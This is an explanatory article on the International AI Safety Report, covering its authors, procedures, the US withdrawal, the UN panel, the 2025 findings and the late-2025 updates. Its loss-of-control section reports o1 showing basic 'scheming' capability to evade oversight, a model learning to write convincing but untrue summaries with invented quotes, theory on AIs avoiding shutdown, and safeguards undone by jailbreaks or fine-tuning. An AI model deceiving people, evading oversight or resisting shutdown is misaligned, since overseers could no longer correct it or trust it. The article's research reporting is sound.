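# The International AI Safety Report: authors and findings of the 2025 edition, its key updates and the 2026 edition

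## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who writes it?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how developers and governments can manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs it. About thirty countries, the European Union (EU), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations (UN) nominate experts who comment on the drafts. The writers collect and assess existing research but do not recommend policies.

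### Origin and editions

The UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries attending, including China and the United States, agreed to support a review of the science on "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models at the time, and the UK commissioned Bengio to lead it. The summit chair's statement, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), required the review to summarise the best existing research, produce no new material, and inform policy without making recommendations.

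An interim version came first, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* by Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, with 75 contributing experts. Bengio's team presented it at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Four documents have followed:

- 29 January 2025: the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- 15 October 2025: the first key update, on capabilities and what they imply for risk, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025).
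- 25 November 2025: the second key update, on technical safeguards and risk management, again by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025).
- 3 February 2026: the second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India.

A key update is a short report, published between full editions, on matters that have changed quickly. The first edition showed the need for one. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before the report came out, OpenAI announced test results for a new model. The results were strong enough that Bengio added a signed note at the front. In the foreword to the first update, he conceded that a yearly report cannot keep up with a field that changes within months, sometimes weeks.

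### What the report covers

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call the subject "general-purpose AI" rather than the earlier "frontier AI", and define it as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and describes photographs fits this definition, but a program that only recommends videos or only recognises faces does not, even if it affects many people.

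Both full editions cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and how people can reduce those risks. By design, they mention the benefits of AI but don't assess them systematically. The 2026 edition narrows the risks it covers to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

### How a draft becomes a report

In February 2024, the UK government published its rules for the interim report and the first edition as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Under these rules, the chair picks the writers and senior advisers, sets the scope, and makes the final decisions on the text, including its wording.

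The writers draft from published research, some of which has not been peer reviewed. The rules allow this because the field moves so fast, but writers are expected to cite only "high-quality" sources and to admit where evidence is weak. Outside specialists then read the early drafts. The 2026 edition acknowledges about seventy informal reviewers. Next, the writers produce a consolidated draft for comment by three groups: the Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international organisations; the senior advisers, who are prominent researchers; and representatives of companies and civil society. The company reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI does not appear among the reviewers of the 2025 edition. The writers, their leads and Bengio go through all the comments and adopt those they think appropriate.

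Under the 2024 rules, the panel has some rights that other reviewers lack. It meets at least twice for each report, and Bengio and the secretariat try to help its members agree. If they can't, Bengio decides. Members then see a near-final version, and any member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The Irish representative did so in the interim report, calling its general tone "excessively negative".

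Both full editions refer to this procedure when they state that the independent experts writing the report had "full discretion over its content". No government or company could strike out a sentence. Under the rules, Bengio has final discretion, so the phrase does not mean that the writers voted on the text or that each of them held a veto.

According to the disclaimer in the 2025 edition, the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported the work. (Since November 2025 the wording has been "does not necessarily represent".) The contributors disagree with each other, in the 2025 edition by their own account on questions both minor and major, which explains why the report carries this disclaimer even though the chair takes "ultimate responsibility" for it. The presence of a famous scientist or China's nominee on the list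 of contributors therefore doesn't prove that either accepts a particular finding.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasoning for the ban on policy recommendations, which is that an assessment that prescribes solutions risks its scientific credibility and gets drawn into world politics. The paper came out of a workshop that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held with the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Such a ban also makes it easier for nominees from China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine to work on one document.

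The UK AI Security Institute and Mila run the secretariat, which recruits writers, organises the review and coordinates edits after the panel has commented. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that was called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. Mila is the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

### The writers and advisers

| Role | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
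| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio |
| Leads | Sören Mindermann (scientific lead), Daniel Privitera (lead writer) | Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl (lead writers) |
| Chapter leads | none | Maksym Andriushchenko, Ben Bucknall, Malcolm Murray |
| Other writers | 28 | 28 (4 core writers, 24 in the writing group) |
| Senior advisers | 32 | 24 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 33 (30 countries, EU, OECD, UN) | 32 (29 countries, EU, OECD, UN) |

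Clare and Prunkl had taken over from Mindermann and Privitera as lead writers by the first key update. Mindermann and Privitera advised Bengio on planning the 2026 edition from February to July 2025 and then stayed on as consultants. Of the 28 writers of the 2025 edition, 13 returned, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, moved up to core writer. Three people who left the writing group, Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South, read drafts of the new edition as informal reviewers.

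Most of the writers work at universities, think tanks or nonprofits, and none in either edition lists a leading AI developer as an employer. The panel and the senior advisers have closer ties to industry. Japan's nominee to the panel in 2025 was Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, and Pascale Fung was a senior adviser to the first edition before she took a job at Meta.

The senior advisers hold very different opinions about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley have warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton thinks AI will spread through society at the pace of earlier technologies and that ordinary institutions can handle much of the risk. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects much smaller economic gains than the industry forecasts. All four advised both editions.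 They may not agree with the result, but their involvement makes it harder for one school of thought to present its assumptions as settled science.

The contributor list for the 2025 edition adds up to 96 experts: Bengio, two leads, 28 writers, 32 senior advisers and 33 panel members. Bengio gives the same number in his foreword. The UK government wrote "100" in its press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, which looks like rounding. Countries and international organisations nominated the 33 panel members, while Bengio chose the writers and senior advisers under the rules. The press release and Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) make a worse error by stating that countries and organisations nominated all of the experts. The official figure for 2026 is "over 100", but the chair, writers, advisers and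 panel total only 92, even with Mindermann and Privitera included, so the official figure presumably includes some reviewers.

### The absence of the United States

In January 2025 the United States' nominee on the panel for the *International AI Safety Report* was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. Six months later the UK government's list of panel members had Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department, in his place. The second key update, from November 2025, still refers to a panel from 30 countries. By February 2026 the United States was no longer represented, which left 29.

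The change is easy to overlook because the launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". That total combines 29 countries with the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state the figures plainly in their summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Bengio's website.

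Bengio confirmed when the edition came out that the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. Nobody has given a public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. The refusal could plausibly be part of a general retreat from international bodies, since the country had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, or it could reflect an objection to the text itself.

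The US government's withdrawal of support has little effect on the content, since researchers at American universities still wrote a good part of the 2026 edition and American companies still reviewed it. The political loss is bigger, because the one assessment that the Bletchley countries set up together no longer has the backing of the government with the most direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

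### How far the climate comparison holds

The UK government and Mila described the first edition as inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The report and the IPCC are both meant to give governments one agreed account of the evidence, but they work very differently.

Scientists in the IPCC's working groups write a long assessment from peer-reviewed literature, and representatives of 195 member states then approve its summary for policymakers line by line. According to Pouget and colleagues, the whole cycle typically takes five to seven years. Governments also help define the questions at the start, as Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. For the AI Safety Report, each government nominates one adviser, who may comment, but no government approves any of it. Bengio's team needs about a year for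 a full edition. It was also able to publish in February 2026 without the United States. Under line-by-line approval, one large country's objection might have delayed the summary for weeks or weakened it.

Pouget and colleagues published the most detailed criticism in August 2024, when only the interim report existed. They thought its scope was too narrow because it left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already have large effects on societies. They also objected that it covered only risks, when many countries care at least as much about benefits. They found the process not inclusive enough, because a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the UK alone drew up the procedures and gave the chair full editorial control. Finally, they pointed out that the writers could use only published sources, while companies hold much of the best data on advanced AI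 privately.

The paper's criticism comes from sympathetic colleagues. Its authors include Kwan Yee Ng, who wrote for both full editions of the report, and Scott Singer, who joined the writing group in 2026. They call these limits "inevitable compromises" for so new an effort. They also acknowledge that government approval slows a report down and can dilute it, and that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, an article on a different body, goes further and treats line-by-line approval as the IPCC's sharpest independence problem.

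The AI Safety Report is more independent than its model, though not by as much as its sponsor suggests. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official page for the first edition, states that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content. That can't be quite right, because officials and companies comment on the drafts, the writers adopt some of the comments, and a UK government institute helps coordinate the edits. It would be accurate to say that they had no control. Bengio controls the content, and he is not neutral, having publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The mixed group of advisers, the right of panel members to print a dissent, and a long list of references that anyone can look up keep his opinions in check.

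The report has done less to address the complaint about representation. Its panel is still drawn from the Bletchley invitation list, with the OECD added later, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries on it.

### The UN's own scientific panel

Two bodies now exist, as Pouget and colleagues proposed. They doubted that any single body could be fast, rigorous and representative of the whole world, so they suggested a broad UN process with deep involvement from member states and a narrow yearly assessment of advanced AI by independent scientists.

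The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed 40 members for three years, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two members from the United States and two from China, so American scientists sit on this panel even though their government has left the other panel. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines.

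The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covers opportunities and risks in seven domains, including health and education, the economy, human rights and child safety. Its scope is far wider than that of the AI Safety Report, whose writers say they narrowed their 2026 edition partly to complement the UN's work. But the central warning in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, would also fit in the AI Safety Report. The UN panel also issues thematic briefs between its annual reports, much as Bengio's team issued key updates. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in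 2026* (2026) describes the first, which appeared on 21 September.

The UN did not follow Pouget and colleagues' advice to have member states help write its reports, as in the IPCC. According to Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, the bloc asked for governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, and richer countries fiercely opposed this. The resulting panel is a second group of independent experts, with broader membership than the AI Safety Report and not much more government involvement. Industry ties are a difficulty for the panel too, because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

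Having the same chair makes it easy for the two bodies to divide the work. Pouget and colleagues had suggested that they share experts, but warned against tying them too closely together. But a government that distrusts Bengio's judgement cannot turn to the UN for an assessment he did not help lead.

The UN panel's members have terms until February 2029, and its next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027. The AI Safety Report has no comparable long-term arrangement. In January 2025 the UK government promised to keep running the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term host, and it confirmed Bengio as chair only for that year. Pouget and colleagues had named three possible hosts: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. By early December 2026, no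 permanent host or third edition had been publicly announced. No key update had appeared that year either, whereas both 2025 updates were out before the end of November.

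## What did the January 2025 edition conclude?

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report concluded that general-purpose AI was improving quickly and already caused several kinds of harm. It also found that evidence of more serious dangers was accumulating and that the methods for managing them were still immature. The findings reflect what was known by 5 December 2024, when the writing ended. The leading models then included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

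### Scaling and the projection to 2030

The International AI Safety Report attributed most of the recent progress to "scaling", which means training models with more computing power ("compute") on more data. Training compute for the leading models had grown about fourfold a year, and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Algorithms had also improved, so each year developers needed roughly a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same performance, although this estimate was less certain.

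The report then projected the compute trend forward from the largest models of 2023, such as GPT-4. Fourfold annual growth gives 4³ = 64 times as much compute by 2026 and 4⁷ = 16,384 times as much by 2030. The published figures, roughly 100x and 10,000x, are these results rounded to the nearest power of ten. The rounded figures imply growth of only about 3.2x a year between 2026 and 2030, but the report was not predicting a slowdown in that period.

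Building such models depends on electricity, chips, data and how fast chips can exchange information. Sevilla and colleagues (2024), whose estimates the report used, thought 10,000x was technically feasible by 2030. The largest training runs would then need 1 to 5 gigawatts of power, and one computing provider had already bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply. Human-written text on the internet might run out by 2030, though images, sound and machine-generated data could fill some of the gap. The International AI Safety Report concluded that growth at this pace would probably become infeasible after the 2020s.

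It was much less clear what the extra compute would achieve. Researchers had found "scaling laws", by which a model's errors in predicting the next word fall predictably as its training compute grows. These laws are observed regularities and are not guaranteed to continue. In a set of seminar slides titled *2025 AI Safety Report*, the computer scientist Knott saw "clearly diminishing returns" in the curve that the International AI Safety Report used to illustrate steady improvement. Both descriptions are fair, because the errors keep falling but each further step requires several times as much compute as the last.

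Experts disagreed about whether scaling and refining existing methods would produce AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Some expected it to, because scale had already overcome many earlier limits. In 2019, for example, the best language model couldn't reliably write a coherent paragraph. Others thought the models relied partly on memorised patterns and lacked common sense or an understanding of cause and effect. In one study, adding obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school maths problems cut the accuracy of a preview version of o1 by 17.5%.

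Longer tasks were another weakness. Wijk and colleagues (2024) gave AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) the same open-ended AI research problems as human engineers. The agents outperformed the humans when both had two hours or less, but did worse than them when both had eight hours.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report concluded that the evidence was compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress over the coming months and years. This range fairly reflected the disagreement among experts, but it was so wide that the forecast would be hard to prove wrong, and it left policymakers with three different futures to plan for.

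### The o3 note and inference scaling

The projection covers only training compute. By late 2024, developers had found that they could also improve a trained model by letting it use more compute on each problem, which is called inference scaling. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote out a long "chain of thought", breaking a problem into steps and trying different approaches before it answered. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that non-specialists can't answer even with internet access, GPT-4 scored 33% in 2023 and GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024. A preview version of o1 scored 70%, about the level of people with a PhD in the relevant field.

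OpenAI then shared the early o3 results that prompted Bengio's late note. The model outscored every earlier one on some of the hardest tests of programming, scientific reasoning and abstract reasoning. Bengio said that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought the abstract reasoning result was out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and asked people to read all the risk assessments with that in mind. He also noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet had information about o3's real-world performance.

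Inference scaling gave developers another way to improve models if larger training runs stopped being worthwhile, but a model that works longer on each answer costs more to run. Bengio noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its model R1 that researchers could reduce this cost. Inference scaling also made released models harder to assess, because anyone who gives a model more time or better tools may get abilities out of it that the developer's tests missed. A review of 16 such enhancements found that they typically used less than 1% of the original training compute and improved a model about as much as five times more training would.

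### Three categories of risk

The International AI Safety Report sorted risks by cause. Malicious use means someone sets out to do harm with AI. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society. The EU's AI Act uses the term differently, to refer to particular models with a high impact.

| Category | Risk | Evidence by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
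| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals | Many reports of scams and sexual deepfakes, but no reliable count |
| | Manipulation of public opinion | Persuasive text is cheap to produce; little evidence on its effect |
| | Cyber offence | Systems can do tasks of low and medium complexity |
| | Biological and chemical attacks | Better written plans; no published test of novices in a laboratory |
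| Malfunctions | Unreliability | Known cases of harm; frequency unclear |
| | Bias | Frequent, by race, gender, age, culture and political opinion |
| | Loss of control | Existing systems lack the necessary abilities |
| Systemic | Job losses and lower wages | Fast adoption; economists disagree about the outcome |
| | Global divide in AI research | A few Western countries and China do most of the work |
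| | Market concentration and single points of failure | A few companies dominate, so one fault could hit many sectors |
| | Environmental damage | Rapid growth in use of energy, water and raw materials |
| | Loss of privacy | Models can leak personal data; no sign of widespread violations |
| | Copyright infringement | Unsettled law; companies disclose less about their training data |

The January 2025 edition treated open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as a factor in many of these risks. Open release helps outside researchers find flaws, but the developer can't recall the copies if someone finds a dangerous flaw. By then, experts broadly agreed that such a release should be judged by its "marginal" risk, meaning how much it adds to what people could already do with other tools.

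In its key findings, the International AI Safety Report also separated well-established harms from risks for which evidence was still emerging. The established harms were scams, intimate deepfakes, sexual images of children, bias, unreliability and privacy violations. "Established" means only that these harms occur. As the table shows, researchers had found no widespread privacy violations, and victims of deepfakes often stay silent out of embarrassment. Developers had only partial remedies for each of these harms.

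The emerging risks included hacking, biological attacks, large job losses and loss of control. Evidence on jobs was still at an early stage. One study estimated that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, but that figure included jobs where AI would make workers more productive as well as jobs that could be lost. Another found that ChatGPT had cut writing jobs posted on one online labour market by 2% within four months, and writers' monthly earnings there by 5.2%. Researchers had also built AI systems that found and exploited some software vulnerabilities on their own.

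### Biological and chemical attacks

Tests of earlier models had suggested that AI gave people no more help with biological weapons than the internet already did, since people wrote no better plans with the models than with a search engine. But when OpenAI tested o1, evaluators rated its plans for reproducing known biological threats above those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time. Some of the plans contained details that the evaluators couldn't find online. Evaluators also preferred o1's laboratory instructions to those of PhD holders in 80% of cases, compared with 55% for GPT-4. OpenAI raised its assessment of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

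The International AI Safety Report gave several reasons for caution about these results. OpenAI had tested whether o1 helps experts, but not whether it helps novices, who are the larger worry because there are far more of them. A good plan is also not enough to make a weapon, since even state programmes had failed at mass production and delivery. Nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work with a model's guidance. The model's instructions often left out crucial safety warnings, so a novice who followed them might have a serious accident. Most of the new evidence on language models came from the company that sold the model, which gave few details of some tests, and treaties and secrecy rules limit what outsiders can check.

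The report also covered AI trained on biological data, whose abilities can be used for both medicine and weapons. The tool EVEscape predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. Such predictions could help vaccine makers prepare, or help someone design a virus that evades existing immunity. One study found that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many hazardous sequences designed with AI, but that an updated version could catch about 97% of them.

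### Loss of control

In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and there is no clear way to regain it. Loss of control could be passive, if people hand over decisions that are too fast or complex to supervise. Most researchers worry about the active kind, in which the systems undermine control. This requires both the ability to do so and something that leads them to use it.

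Experts agreed that existing AI systems were not able to escape control. The International AI Safety Report listed ten capabilities that, in combination, might help a system do so, including deception, hacking, self-replication and awareness of being tested. OpenAI ran or commissioned tests of o1 for all ten. One outside organisation concluded that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning that it could identify ways to reach a goal by evading oversight. This falls far short of being able to escape control.

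As for the reason, someone might deliberately build a system to resist control. More often, researchers feared misalignment, in which a system's behaviour conflicts with what its developers and users intend. Two causes had experimental support:

- Faulty feedback. In one experiment, people with too little time rated a model's summaries of texts. The model learned to write summaries that were more convincing and less true, some of them with invented quotations.
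- The wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded a program for picking up a coin in a video game, where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved it, the program ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

The second experiment involved a narrow system, and there was little evidence that this problem was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

Theorists argued more generally that almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can interfere, so a capable system with the wrong goal would usually have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Some mathematical models support this, but a key one falsely assumes that a system is equally likely to draw every possible lesson from its training. It is also unclear what it means for a language model to have a "goal".

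Experts disagreed about the likelihood of losing control of AI within the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought its severity made it worth attention. The report did not give the number of experts who held each view. It said that much of the disagreement depended on how fast AI would advance. If progress was extremely rapid, the capabilities needed for loss of control could not be ruled out within several years; otherwise, they were unlikely to arrive that soon. The possible outcomes ranged up to human extinction, though the report noted that computer viruses have long spread beyond anyone's control without bringing down the internet.

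### Why tests and training fell short

Developers mostly assessed their models with what the International AI Safety Report called "spot checks", trying a model in a set of specific situations. They can't calculate in advance when a model will fail, because training adjusts billions of numbers and they can't explain what most of those numbers do. A test therefore shows only how a model behaved on the questions the testers thought of, and users will ask millions of others, in thousands of languages. Within days of o1's release, users had found ways around its safety training.

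Adversarial training had a similar weakness. Developers collect inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. With low to moderate effort, attackers usually found inputs that the developers had missed. Training methods also tended to suppress harmful abilities without removing them. In one study, further training on only ten harmful examples undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5. The writers concluded that no existing method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs.

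Outsiders were less able than developers to assess the models. Companies shared little about their training data, methods and internal test results, for commercial and sometimes safety reasons. Outside evaluators could often only send a model questions and read its answers, and some had just a few days to test it before release. To measure a dangerous ability, they also needed a version that did not refuse dangerous requests, which companies only sometimes provided. Governments therefore depended on the companies for much of the information needed to regulate them. Competition also gave the companies a reason to spend less time on safety.

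### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" comes from rapid progress combined with poor measurement. Some risks appear suddenly. The report's example is academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Preparation is more valuable the faster a risk appears, because reacting afterwards is less useful. But while the evidence is incomplete, a government can't know whether the risk will appear at all, or whether it already has. Its measures may prove useless or unnecessary if it acts early, but if it waits for proof, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to prevent the harm.

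The cheating example shows that AI risks can grow quickly, but schools could still change their exams afterwards. The dilemma is much harder for a risk like a biological attack, because there might be no clear proof of the risk until an attack happens.

The report described two kinds of scheme that might ease the choice. In one, a company or government decides in advance which findings will trigger which protections. One developer, for example, had promised several layers of defence once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. In the other, developers must provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft and railways do. Both let governments postpone costly measures without simply waiting. But both rely on the same spot checks, so they may fail if those checks miss a danger.

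The writers did not say which way governments should lean, but one of them, Stephen Casper, did so elsewhere. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It points out that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. It proposes that governments first use regulation to gather information, and sets out 15 goals that would help them identify and study risks. This avoids much of the dilemma, because the information is useful even if the danger never appears.

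### Reception at the Paris summit

Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, welcomed the report on publication as an evidence base that would "inform crucial discussions" at the AI Action Summit, according to Electronic Specifier's *First International AI safety report*. Bengio presented it at the École normale supérieure in Paris on 6 February 2025, a few days before the summit. He told the audience that proof of additional risks, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, was "steadily appearing", The Sun (Malaysia) reported in *International report warns against loss of control over AI*.

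The leaders' declaration of 11 February, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, does not mention the report. In its one paragraph on trust and safety, the leaders commend the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul and promise further work on transparency and the integrity of information. The declaration covers several of the report's systemic risks, including jobs, energy use, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries, but it omits hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Transformer's *Leaked* had published a draft of the declaration the week before, and experts had already called it a "wasted opportunity".

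Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the summit's statement. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The UK government had commissioned the report, which was written for the summit.

The US vice president, JD Vance, began by saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). He added that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, mainly promoted France's nuclear electricity to AI companies, using the slogan "plug, baby, plug" (Associated Press, 2025, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*).

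*What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the technology trade body techUK, still listed the report's publication among the summit's four main results. A review in the library of AI for Good, a UN programme, better reflected the summit's mood. It described the report as long and "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules", and said a former Chinese ambassador to the UK had suggested "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read).

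### Criticism from both sides

Critics who thought the safety debate too speculative mostly attacked the regulation they expected it to produce. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance's speech as a rejection of risk-averse, precautionary rules. That is an argument about policy, and the report did not recommend any policies. Some of the press missed this distinction. A caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) said the report pushed for tighter regulation. The charge of speculation is stronger against the pages on loss of control, which rely heavily on theory and artificial experiments, but the report acknowledged this and included the sceptics' position alongside the others.

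Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objected to the report's focus on technical fixes, which Dobbe thought would mislead governments. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, which developed to address hazards in complex engineered systems. Researchers in this field treat safety as a property of the whole system, including software, operators, managers and rules, so nobody can build it into a model alone. For example, a model can do exactly what its developer intended and still cause harm in a badly run hospital. Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

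The report had already partly addressed this. It included a passage on system safety engineering, which Dobbe welcomed, and noted that a system can work correctly and still be dangerous. It also warned that scientists alone could not manage the risks. Still, most of the chapter on risk management covers techniques for training, testing and monitoring models, and system safety does not appear in the executive summary, which is all many officials would read.

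Dobbe's other complaint is harder to answer. The 2025 edition doesn't explain how its writers chose the risks it lists, or what the list might be missing. Bengio and colleagues did give a reason when they shortened the list a year later. They said the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest.

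## What did the two key updates of late 2025 add?

The first key update, published in October 2025, describes how new training methods had improved general-purpose AI and what this meant for several risks. The second, published in November, describes how developers and governments were trying to manage those risks. Bengio's team introduced the updates because a yearly report was too slow. In January 2025, "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps, were new and nobody knew how much they would matter. Nine months later, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) described them as unremarkable tools that millions of people used daily.

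Each update is less than a tenth as long as the January edition and covers only selected subjects on which there was new evidence. Fourteen writers worked on the first update and nine on the second, not counting the leads.

### How reasoning models work

The January edition attributed most recent progress to larger training runs. In October, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) attributed many of the past year's biggest gains to what developers did after the main training run.

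The most important technique was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Developers had long used it to make chatbots follow instructions and converse naturally, with rewards based on people's ratings. The newer version uses tasks whose results a computer can check, such as answering a maths question with a known solution or writing a program that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Developers combine this training with inference scaling.

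Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that the improvements came "largely without the need for larger training runs", and inferred that AI was more likely to keep improving than to plateau. The update itself is more cautious, noting that the four largest training runs so far all produced models released in 2025, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new methods from that of larger training runs.

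Researchers also disagreed about whether these models really reason. In one experiment, the models failed on problems above a certain level of complexity, even with ample computing power. In another, scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from sophisticated pattern-matching.

### Test results in 2025

In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, enough for a gold medal. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% during the year. By September 2026, models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

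Scores rose as quickly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of small and medium-sized problems from real software projects. The best models solved almost none of them at the start of 2024, about 40% late that year and over 60% by mid-2025. According to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the figure had passed 70% by the day the update came out.

Bengio and colleagues warned that models had memorised part of this test. An analysis had found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' outputs and the test's problems, compared with 18% for similar tests. In February 2026 OpenAI confirmed that models had seen some of the problems in training, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI said that the test had lost its value, both for this reason and because many of the automatic checks it had audited rejected correct solutions.

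The update also used the "50% time horizon", a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR times skilled professionals on a set of software tasks, then has an AI agent attempt each task several times. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The horizon is the completion time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third,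 never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Bengio and colleagues reported that the longest horizon had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. If GPT-5's 137 minutes is taken as the end point, the horizon grew 7.6-fold, doubling about every four months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled every seven months on average since 2019.

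The time horizon has since grown too long for the tasks used to measure it. In early 2026 METR estimated it at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Since May 2026 METR has called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models were still weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

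### Weaker results at work

Reasoning models learn from problems with checkable answers, which most office work lacks. Researchers gave AI agents 175 tasks at a simulated small software firm, such as gathering information and writing emails, and even the best agents finished 30% of them. In simulated customer service, they completed fewer than 40% of tasks. Bengio and colleagues attributed this partly to the agents' inability to build up knowledge of an organisation and its people the way a human colleague does.

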